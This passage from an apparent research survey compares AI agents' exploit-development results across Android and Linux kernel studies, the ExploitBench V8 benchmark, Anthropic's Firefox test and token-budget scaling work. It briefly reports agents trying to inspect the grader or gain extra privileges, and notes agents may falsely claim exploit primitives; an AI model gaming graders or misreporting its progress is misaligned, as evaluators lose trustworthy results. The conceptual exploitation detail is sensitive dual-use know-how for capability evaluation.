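The success rate is therefore 45% of the bugs that the agent triggered, 11% of those it tried to trigger, or about one in 600 of the original list. The 45% is the closest to a CTF score because CTF players also start with a bug that an attacker can reach. But CTF organisers make sure that each challenge has a solution, and nobody can guarantee this for the 38 Android bugs. The agent concluded that five of them could not be used to gain root access. If it was right about all five, it exploited 17 of the remaining 33, or 52%.

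That is similar to the 50% and 67% that the Ricerca agents achieved on kernel puzzles. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was working on real kernels, is a newer model than either of theirs, and its successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time. The Ricerca agents had up to three one-hour attempts per puzzle.

The Ricerca agents sometimes corrupted the heap without noticing and then continued with it in that state. The successful Android exploits avoided this problem: all 17 checked that a step had worked before continuing, and 16 used safeguards such as running risky steps in a separate process or limiting retries. The Android agents also knew many published techniques and could adapt them to Android's restrictions.

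KASLR was a weaker barrier than its presence on the list suggests. *Aftershock* points out that attackers already had a way around it on both the virtual devices and Google's Pixel phones, so the agents could locate the kernel's code and global data. They often still needed the addresses of particular heap objects, but three exploits succeeded without gaining the ability to read kernel memory. The study is therefore much better evidence about Android's other defenses than about KASLR.

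Agents ran out of their $1,250 budget on 16 of the 21 bugs without a verified exploit. In 14 of those cases, they never gained root. In the other two, they had a working exploit during development but used up the budget trying to pass the independent test. Many of these runs made partial progress using debugging tools, for example by pausing the kernel at the right moment to win a race, but the agents then had trouble producing an app that worked without those tools. CTF players face the same difficulty when an exploit works under a debugger on the local copy but not on the server.

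Ten of the 38 bugs already had public exploits, and the agent succeeded on seven of them (70%), compared with ten of the other 28 (36%). A gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. People may have published exploits for the easier bugs first, or the model may have seen some of the exploits in training. The agent couldn't look them up during the test.

Successful exploits cost a median of $321 in model fees. Failures cost more, averaging about $985 each, which brought the whole project to $28,770, or $1,692 per verified exploit. An attacker who can't tell in advance which bugs will yield a working exploit would have to budget closer to $1,692 for each one.

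The researchers ran each exploit ten times on fresh virtual devices. The median success rate was 90%, and 15 of the 17 exploits worked at least eight times. The other two worked three times and once, even after the agent had tried to improve them. Both depended on winning a difficult race condition, while the most reliable exploits either didn't depend on chance or could safely retry after a failed attempt.

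The agent also adapted nine of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 tests succeeded. Both failures involved the same bug, whose timing differed on the Pixel 9. Google patched eight combinations of bug and phone during the study, and the fixes reached the phones a median of 181 days after they appeared in Linux. An exploit that takes the agent less than a day of work could therefore remain useful for months.

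These results contradict the Arizona State team's conclusion as a general rule, because the agent completed the critical steps of 17 real exploits without an expert. They do support the team's view that races are especially hard. The two studies used different models and had different requirements. The agent in the Android study could fail on some bugs, and did on 21, but the kernelCTF team needed to exploit one particular bug, and an agent that succeeds on half the bugs it tries may still need help with that one.

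### A thousand kernel bugs in one run

OpenAI went further by letting its agents find the bugs as well. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) reports that one automated run, costing $1.2 million, found 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote patches for them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

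According to *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026), the system's scout agents chose parts of the kernel to examine, and analyst agents searched them for suspicious code. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected bug in a virtual machine. Exploit agents then tested the confirmed bugs against defenses including KASLR and SMEP.

The agents started with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). They wrote 1,169 working exploits, and OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities after grouping variants. The virtual machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its security protections on. The average cost, including failures and patches, was $1,279 per exploitable vulnerability.

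OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in *Aftershock*. That run exploited 166 vulnerabilities for $513,690, about $3,095 each. The newer model found 5.7 times as many at 41% of the cost per vulnerability, although developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. The July cost per vulnerability was higher than the $1,692 per exploit in *Aftershock*, even though *Aftershock* targeted Android, which is more restrictive. This is probably in part because OpenAI's agents had to find the bugs themselves, while the Android agents started from published fixes.

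The run shows that the model could exploit a very large number of real kernel bugs without an expert's help on each one, but 948 out of 1,724 is not equivalent to a 55% solve rate on CTF challenges. A CTF player has to solve the challenge that the organisers set, whereas the agents chose which bugs to look for and may have found mostly the kinds they were good at exploiting. The run therefore doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a bug that someone else had picked.

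Radar Digital reports that OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so other researchers can't check how new the techniques are. *Aftershock* offers some independent support. Shehada and Qian believe five strategies and techniques in their Android exploits are new, and they published descriptions of all five.

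## Browser engine challenges

Nearly every web page contains JavaScript code, which the browser runs using a component called the JavaScript engine. Chrome, Edge and related browsers use V8, and Firefox uses SpiderMonkey. In a browser engine challenge, the solver writes a script that exploits a bug in the engine to do something JavaScript doesn't allow, such as reading a secret file. A real attacker could put a similar script on a website to attack its visitors.

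### How a wrong assumption corrupts memory

As in a kernel challenge, the solver's own program runs on the target, so it can use a leaked address within the same run.

The bugs often come from the way engines make JavaScript fast. A JavaScript variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so a simple engine has to check the type before every operation. Modern engines save time by recording the types a program uses as it runs. Once a function has run many times with the same types, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code that assumes those types will continue. The compiler also adds quick checks to this code, and if one fails, the engine returns to the slower method.

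Suppose a function has returned the first coordinate of a point thousands of times. The compiled version may read the bytes at a fixed distance from the start of the object and treat them as a number. If the compiler wrongly removes the check that the object is a point, an attacker can pass in a different object that stores an address at that distance, and the function leaks the address by returning it as an ordinary number. This type confusion can also work the other way, making the engine treat a number the attacker chose as an address.

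V8 also compiles WebAssembly, a compact code format that lets programs written in languages such as C run on web pages. A mistake in applying WebAssembly's type rules can cause the same kind of confusion.

### The V8 sandbox

The V8 sandbox limits what an attacker gains from such a bug. It keeps a page's JavaScript objects in one region of memory, where they refer to each other by distance from the start of the region instead of by full address. An attacker who corrupts one of these distances can reach only memory inside the region, which excludes return addresses, the C library and the rest of the process.

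A solver can have full read and write access inside the V8 sandbox and still be unable to take control of the program. Escaping the sandbox usually takes a further weakness, such as V8 using an unchecked value from inside the sandbox when it works on memory outside. Researchers therefore count an escape as a separate achievement.

Browsers have a second barrier with a similar name, the process sandbox, which restricts what a tab's whole process can do to the computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Anthropic, compares code execution in V8 to taking over an entire tab. To control the computer, the attacker still has to get past the process sandbox.

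Google pays for V8 exploits through v8CTF, a contest similar to kernelCTF. The first person to exploit a given bug in a given deployed version of V8 and retrieve the flag from Google's server earns $10,000. Known, patched bugs (N-days) also qualify.

### What ExploitBench asks for

ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University published in May 2026, tests whether models can do the kind of work v8CTF rewards. It contains 41 patched V8 bugs, which Lee and Brumley all date to 2024 or later, although at least one has an official number from 2023. For each bug, the agent receives a short description, the patch, V8's source code and working copies of the vulnerable engine. The agent has 300 turns to build an exploit. The V8 sandbox, ASLR, stack canaries and the engine's other normal defenses stay on.

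The benchmark divides the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 the highest:

| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Coverage | 2 | Running the patched function and the patched lines |
| 4: Triggering | 3 | A different outcome in the vulnerable and fixed versions, a memory-error report, and a crash |
| 3: Inside the sandbox | 4 | Finding an object's address, forging an object, and reading and writing within the region |
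| 2: Beyond the sandbox | 5 | Leaks that locate the program, the C library and the stack, plus reading and writing anywhere in the process |
| 1: Control | 2 | Redirecting execution and running chosen code |

An agent can easily claim, by mistake or deliberately, to have a primitive it doesn't have. To catch this, ExploitBench uses challenge-response checks, in which the engine sets a problem that only a working primitive can solve. In the test for reading beyond the sandbox, the secret is a random 64-bit number, so a guess has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being right. The engine reports the result through a separate channel, so a script can't pass by printing "read successful".

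The checks for control work similarly. To test redirection, the engine picks a random address during the run and records whether execution reaches exactly that address. To test code execution, it generates a random name, and the exploit must rename the engine's main thread to it, which JavaScript cannot do. The grader runs every primitive test three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs succeed.

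An audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, and none earned credit for it. It also found 19 serious cases in which agents tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and the benchmark blocked them. These checks are stricter than those in ExploitGym, where a second model judges whether a captured flag came from the intended bug. The stricter checks may also reject some real exploits that work only part of the time.

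### Results by tier

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each model reached each level in at least one of three attempts. In these baseline results, every model used the same simple harness with no prompting along the way.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the sandbox | Beyond the sandbox | Redirected execution | Code execution | Average cost per attempt |
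|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
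| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

The eight public models nearly always reached the vulnerable code, as expected, since the patch shows where it is. They triggered the bug in 135 of 328 combinations of model and bug (41%), though the stronger models did so in more than half of theirs. They built a primitive inside the sandbox in 54 combinations and got beyond the sandbox in only two, both with GPT-5.5.

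Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 bugs, or 44%. Escaping the sandbox was its hardest step, as it was for the public models, though it escaped far more often than they did. It had a primitive inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and got beyond the sandbox on 21, by far its largest loss at any step. The loss was even larger in single attempts, with 99 of 123 producing a primitive inside the sandbox and 41 getting beyond it. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no barrier within the ladder, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it got beyond the sandbox.

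The 44% score counts a bug as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded. On the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited, it typically succeeded in two of the three attempts, so its success rate per attempt across all the bugs was probably around 30%. Its 123 attempts cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it exploited. That is well below the $10,000 v8CTF bounty, although a contest entry also has to work against the version Google is currently running.

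In a second variant, the harness prompted the model when it went too long without submitting anything, neared the turn limit or stopped early. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 bugs this way, two fewer than in the baseline. Across the two variants it exploited 21 different bugs, 13 of them in both, five only in the baseline and three only with prompts. The extra three may have come from having three more attempts rather than from the prompts. The prompts made a larger difference for other models. The number of bugs for which GPT-5.5 obtained a primitive inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

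GPT-5.5 also ran in Codex CLI, achieving code execution on one bug at about $10 per attempt instead of $51. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the public leaderboard later credited it with two bugs. The better harness helped, but GPT-5.5 still trailed Mythos Preview by nearly as much.

Lee and Brumley doubt that the 300-turn limit explains the public models' failures, because the failed runs didn't cluster at the limit. Mythos Preview usually reached code execution between turns 110 and 200, so the limit allowed complete exploits, though a slower model might have needed more turns.

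Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements of the Claude models, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the measurements and gave the researchers the logs to verify. Who ran them matters less than it would in a study with human judges, because the engine does the grading.

### Bug type and the CVE-2023-6702 exploit

The public models did best on type confusion in WebAssembly. Its type system is small, the relevant code is in one place, and Lee and Brumley describe the route from the bug to a primitive as short and well documented. The public models obtained no primitives from bugs in the JIT compiler. To exploit one, a solver has to work out how several rounds of optimisation change the code and when the engine will compile it. These bugs also rarely crash the engine, because the compiler's mistake produces wrong machine code without necessarily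 causing an invalid memory access. An agent that relies on crashes for feedback may not notice that it has triggered the bug.

Of Mythos Preview's 18 successes, six were WebAssembly bugs, three were bugs in the JIT compiler and related parts of V8, and nine came from a group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley conclude that bug type matters much less once a model is strong enough. The three successes in the JIT compiler and related parts show that such bugs were no longer too hard for models to exploit. However, the researchers grouped the other nine by age rather than type, so the breakdown can't show whether Mythos Preview did equally well on each type.

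The most surprising exploit was for one of the older bugs, CVE-2023-6702. Previously published exploits for it depended on chance, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the original v8CTF exploit's author had once discussed the same plan privately but dismissed it as too complex. No public write-up described the technique, according to Lee's account in Cheng and colleagues.

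The reliability matters in practice because a real attacker may get only one try before the target crashes or somebody notices. The case is also good evidence that the model did more than copy a published solution, although it could have learned about the bug and V8 exploitation in general from public sources.

### Scores since May

Later ExploitBench scores are hard to compare because developers summarise the 16 capabilities in different ways. Mythos Preview has at least three scores. It achieved code execution on 44% of the bugs, and its baseline average on the leaderboard was 9.55 of the 16 capabilities, or 60%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives it 69%, probably because that figure pools the capabilities from several attempts.

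The same June article lists 40% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for Claude Mythos 5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI ran without its production safeguards.

OpenAI pools five attempts per bug, and code execution is one of the 16 capabilities, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% means that it achieved code execution at least once on each of the 41 bugs. Four months earlier, the best model had achieved it on 18 bugs, with three attempts per bug.

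Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, gives a rate per attempt instead. The model achieved code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%), half of them with prompts to keep going. It averaged 11.80 capabilities without the prompts and 12.61 with them. OpenAI's 100% and Anthropic's 54% measure different things, so the two models' abilities may differ less than these percentages do.

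OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen the old bugs in training, so it built a newer set of 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026. Agents had to achieve code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says the 300-turn limit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% with fewer limits.

Much of the fall from 100% to 39% may come from the scoring. The share of 20 bugs solved at least once has to be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% must be an average over several attempts or targets. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have exploited well over half of the bugs at least once. OpenAI also warns that some of the bugs may not allow code execution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), during this test the model found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it could not have learned from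 published solutions.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but neither model appears to have a published ExploitBench score yet, and nor does GPT-6.2 Astra. A score for GPT-6.2 Astra would add little information, because its predecessor already has the maximum score.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's safeguards activated on every cyber test it ran, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.2 behaves the same way, an ordinary user should expect a score near Opus 4.8's 40%.

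Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Finding a bug is only the first stage of an exploit, so this figure doesn't measure how well either model can exploit the bugs it finds.

### Anthropic's Firefox test

Anthropic and Mozilla built a second browser test from bugs in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in version 148. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found, along with the inputs that cause them. The model works in a container with SpiderMonkey and has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires code execution beyond what JavaScript allows. Anthropic runs five trials per category, or 250 in total, and the model starts each trial from that category's crashes.

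| Model | Reported | Full exploits (of 250) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 181 | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 22 | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 245 | 98.0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, which doesn't name the test but lists the same 88.4% for Mythos 5.

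Anthropic gives half credit to a run that gains control of a processor register, a small storage location inside the processor, but doesn't complete the exploit. Opus 5 got at least that far in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from completing the exploit, which Opus 5 did in 60% of those runs and Mythos 5 in 98%.

The 98% for Mythos 5.1 doesn't mean that it can exploit 98% of Firefox bugs. The model looks through all the available crashes and chooses one worth developing, so many of the 245 exploits may use the same few bugs. It also starts with inputs that trigger the bugs, and the container lacks the browser's process sandbox and other outer defenses.

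Mythos Preview had a lower success rate when Anthropic gave it particular bugs to exploit. Anthropic reports that the model built eight working code-execution exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. That is 44%, the same share as in ExploitBench and well below the 72.4% it scored when it could choose among crashes. Eighteen patches are too few for the match with ExploitBench to mean much, but a lower rate makes sense when the model can't choose which bug to exploit.

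Other tests included the process sandbox. Anthropic says Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes. OpenAI says that in an expert-led assessment, GPT-6 Astra built an exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a web page. These examples show that models can complete such an attack, but neither comes with a success rate.

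By October, an open-weight model could attack Firefox too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments by the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model compromised six recent Firefox releases. Just loading a page could let an attacker read any file on the user's computer, and the attack cost about $1,000 in computation. In May, its predecessor GLM 5.1 had built primitives on only three V8 bugs and never escaped the sandbox. The targets differ, so comparing these results doesn't directly measure improvement, but the Firefox attack shows that browser exploitation is no longer limited to a few closed models.

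### Strong in contests, zero out of three in the lab

Macaulay and colleagues followed the 2025–26 contest season and found models unexpectedly strong at browser challenges. But in the Ricerca study, which used challenges from much the same season, neither of the two agents solved any of the three JavaScript engine challenges.

Failing all three challenges is very weak evidence that an agent can't solve this kind of challenge. An agent with a 50% solve rate would fail all three one time in eight, and the result rules out only solve rates above about 63%, with 95% confidence. Each agent also built a primitive on one of the three, so each made some progress that its score of zero doesn't include.

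The models' release dates explain more of the score of zero in the Ricerca study. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in the study, completed 0.8% of its trials in Anthropic's Firefox test. An agent with that success rate would fail all nine attempts (three at each of three challenges) 93% of the time. Contest challenges can be easier than real Firefox bugs, so the model's true rate may have been higher, but a score of zero is still the result to expect from the other evidence. Release dates can't fully explain the score, because contest players in early 2026 had access to much the same public models.

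The players had more time, and their results pooled many attempts. Each Ricerca attempt had a one-hour limit, while a contest team can keep an agent running for much longer. In successful ExploitBench runs, Opus 4.7 took an average of 64 minutes to build its first primitive inside the V8 sandbox. Mythos Preview took 76 minutes to do this and about two hours to get beyond the sandbox. A one-hour limit would have stopped many of these runs before they succeeded.

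Public research could make V8 challenges easier for models than their reputation suggests. Researchers have published many V8 exploits, and exploits for different bugs use the same basic primitives, such as finding an object's address and forging an object. Lee and Brumley saw agents draw on this general knowledge instead of reproducing a particular published exploit. Contest organisers can also make a challenge easier by planting a simpler bug or by turning off the V8 sandbox, which removes the step where public models nearly always failed.

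At least one of the three Ricerca challenges used QuickJS, a much smaller engine with a different internal design, so knowledge of V8 would have helped less there. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by giving one model equally difficult bugs in a well-documented engine and an obscure one. The differences in time and in how the studies count solves are better established and, with the tiny sample, are enough to explain why the two studies' results differ.

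## Reasoning models and larger token budgets

Contest teams could use many more tokens on each challenge than the Ricerca researchers allowed their agents. They can do this by using a model trained to reason at length, letting one attempt run longer, or starting more independent attempts. Researchers often change two or three of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a higher score.

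### Why exploitation rewards all three

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or runs a command. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, was an early example. Many newer models let the user choose how much they reason.

A longer attempt lets the agent take more actions while keeping what it has learned. A fresh attempt discards both that knowledge and any earlier mistakes, so it helps most when the agent has been pursuing the wrong bug.

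All three help because the agent can test each guess against the program. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a blog post from January 2026, gives two conditions for solving a type of problem by using more tokens. The agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Exploit development meets both conditions, so a team can run ten attempts and keep one that works without having a person review the others.

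Heelan tested agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, with six combinations of defenses and goals. Each agent had ten runs with a limit of 30 million tokens, and most challenges took less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, which was more than the original limit. These budgets may not be enough for a major browser's much larger engine.

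### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment on longer attempts that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. Each organisation tested models released before November 2025 and models released during that month on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's harness condensed older history to keep attempts within the context window, and Irregular's did something similar.

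A budget of this size is smaller than it sounds because it counts everything the model reads, and the model rereads its history at every step. An agent that carries a 100,000-token history through 500 steps uses 50 million tokens but writes few of them. At AISI's limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

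Larger token budgets raised success rates for older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, readers might have concluded that the models lacked the skill to solve them. AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, although comparing models with similar harnesses suggests that the model matters.

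The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, which is log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so the gain is

(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points per doubling

Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since in this example it predicts a success rate of zero at about 1 million tokens and more than 100% at large enough budgets.

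Both organisations' suites mix pwn with other skills. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* lists binary exploitation alongside cryptography and network protocols. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's suite as 71 tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. In AISI's suite, 8% is only five or six tasks. Any number of them could be pwn, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger budget helps with pwn.

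### Human time and token use

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from mid-2026, examines why larger budgets keep revealing new solves. AISI compared how long a task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any tested model had needed to solve it. The data covered 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The relationship followed a power law:

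tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b

AISI puts the exponent b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. These figures rise faster than the formula allows. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the figures imply about a thousand times as many. The figures may be very rough, or the exponent may describe human time as a function of tokens. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so the general trend is more reliable than its exact slope.

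A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model solves with 80% probability. The best models' estimated horizon rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, and another recent model's rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

The best models' horizon grew sevenfold while the token budget grew 20-fold. If tokens were the only limit and the tokens needed rose in proportion to human time, the horizon would have grown 20-fold. The smaller increase suggests that models also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as losing track of earlier results or following a bad plan.

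The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

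McFadyen and colleagues studied where the improvement comes from, using ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On AISI's suite, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. The gains in tasks solved and in consistency were largest on the hardest tasks. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so none of their scores is an upper limit on what they can solve. In AISI's follow-up, however, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

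### What a success costs

To measure whether an attack is affordable, Irregular proposed cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Counting only the successful run would understate the cost. The run that produced Heelan's hardest QuickJS exploit cost about $50, but four agents were running in parallel and the total was closer to $150.

As the token cap on each attempt rises, the cost per success first falls and then rises. A very low cap stops nearly every attempt before the exploit is finished, so almost all the money is spent on failures. A higher cap lets more attempts finish, but beyond some point most of the attempts still running are stuck, and raising the cap further mainly makes failures more expensive. The cost per success keeps falling only while each additional success costs less than the average so far.

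This curve comes from AISI's 5%-to-30% example. The table applies the same logarithmic rule to other budgets and assumes that every attempt uses its full budget.

| Token cap per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 1.3% | 93 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

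The model uses the fewest tokens per success with a cap of about 3 million tokens. AISI recommends finding the cap that minimizes tokens per success, in order to measure capability without using more tokens than necessary. In this example, an evaluator who stopped at that cap would report a success rate of 8%, although the model reaches 30% with a cap of 50 million. The lower cap is better suited to someone who wants many successes and doesn't mind which challenges they come from.

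Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, provide real figures for the rising part of the curve. They ran the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, which cover pwn and other categories. With a cap of $0.80 per run, 89 of the 117 runs succeeded at a total cost of $30.43, or $0.34 per success. Raising the cap to $2.10 produced 12 more successes for another $18.45, or $1.54 each. (The paper lists $1.03 and $1.45 per solve for the two caps, apparently because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one.)

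### One long attempt or several short ones

The best way to divide a token budget depends on how much uninterrupted work a challenge requires. If the model in the table had an 8.1% chance of solving every challenge with 3 million tokens, 16 attempts at a challenge would succeed at least once 74% of the time. Together they would use 48 million tokens, slightly less than one long attempt, which has a 30% chance of success. But 8.1% is an average over many tasks, and no number of 3-million-token attempts will solve a challenge that needs at least 20 million tokens in a single attempt.

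McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, six models averaged 65.7% with one attempt and 72.0% with ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, the average rose from 41.7% to 60.6%.

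Splitting the token budget across several attempts started to help on TerminalBench only when the total was between 5 and 10 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on the exam. An agent in a command line has to build on earlier results over many steps, so each attempt needs enough tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

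The comparison didn't include AISI's cyber tasks. Pwn challenges are more like TerminalBench tasks than exam questions, because each stage of an exploit builds on earlier ones. Splitting a small token budget across attempts would probably make most of them run out of tokens before the last stage, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on pwn challenges.

CyberBinGym shows how much repeated full-length attempts help. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks. The agent exploited 11.7% of the tasks on average with one attempt, 20% with two and 25% with three. These rates correspond to two tasks solved twice and three solved once, or seven successes in 60 runs. The agent solved no task all three times, so a single failure was weak evidence that it could not solve a task.

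Each attempt cost about $36, and the researchers ran all three even after a success. The cost per exploited task rose from about $305 with one attempt to $426 with three, because later attempts often repeated an earlier success or failed on the same difficult tasks. The researchers did not try a single attempt with three times the budget, so the experiment can't show whether that would have been a better use of the money.

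### Tests of exploitation alone

There is little direct evidence on how reasoning affects exploitation. In PwnGPT, o1-preview solved only one more challenge than GPT-4o when given only the decompiled code, and the two models may have differed in ways other than reasoning. Wijayadi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the reasoning setting of a single model, Codex. Without reasoning, it triggered the bug in six of 20 tasks and exploited none. With maximum reasoning, it triggered the bug in 18 and exploited five.

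In one of these tasks, the agent with maximum reasoning found the faulty length check, confirmed the overflow and built an exploit. Without reasoning, the agent spent the attempt feeding altered inputs to an unrelated part of the program. Some of its commands also timed out, so poor tool use contributed to the failure.

Maximum reasoning cost $31.42 per task, compared with $2.33 without reasoning, so the same money would have paid for 13 attempts without reasoning. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task per attempt would fail all 20 tasks about two times in three at one attempt each, but with 13 attempts it would have a 23% chance of solving a given task, close to the 25% success rate Codex achieved with maximum reasoning. The experiment shows that reasoning greatly improves a single attempt, but many cheap attempts without reasoning might do as well.

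ExploitGym has the best evidence on longer attempts. Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per task, with defenses turned off. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes and then made almost no progress. Claude Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end. This fits AISI's finding that newer models make better use of a large budget.

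In the Ricerca re-runs, Opus 4.6 solved more challenges with new attempts and double the time. The same model gained almost nothing from extra time in ExploitGym, so the new attempts may have mattered more than the extra hour. But the targets differed, and a model might make slow progress on a puzzle even if it quickly gets stuck on real software. The Ricerca agents also did much better when they received logs of their own failed attempts. This combines a fresh start with knowledge from earlier attempts, which neither a longer run nor an independent one does.

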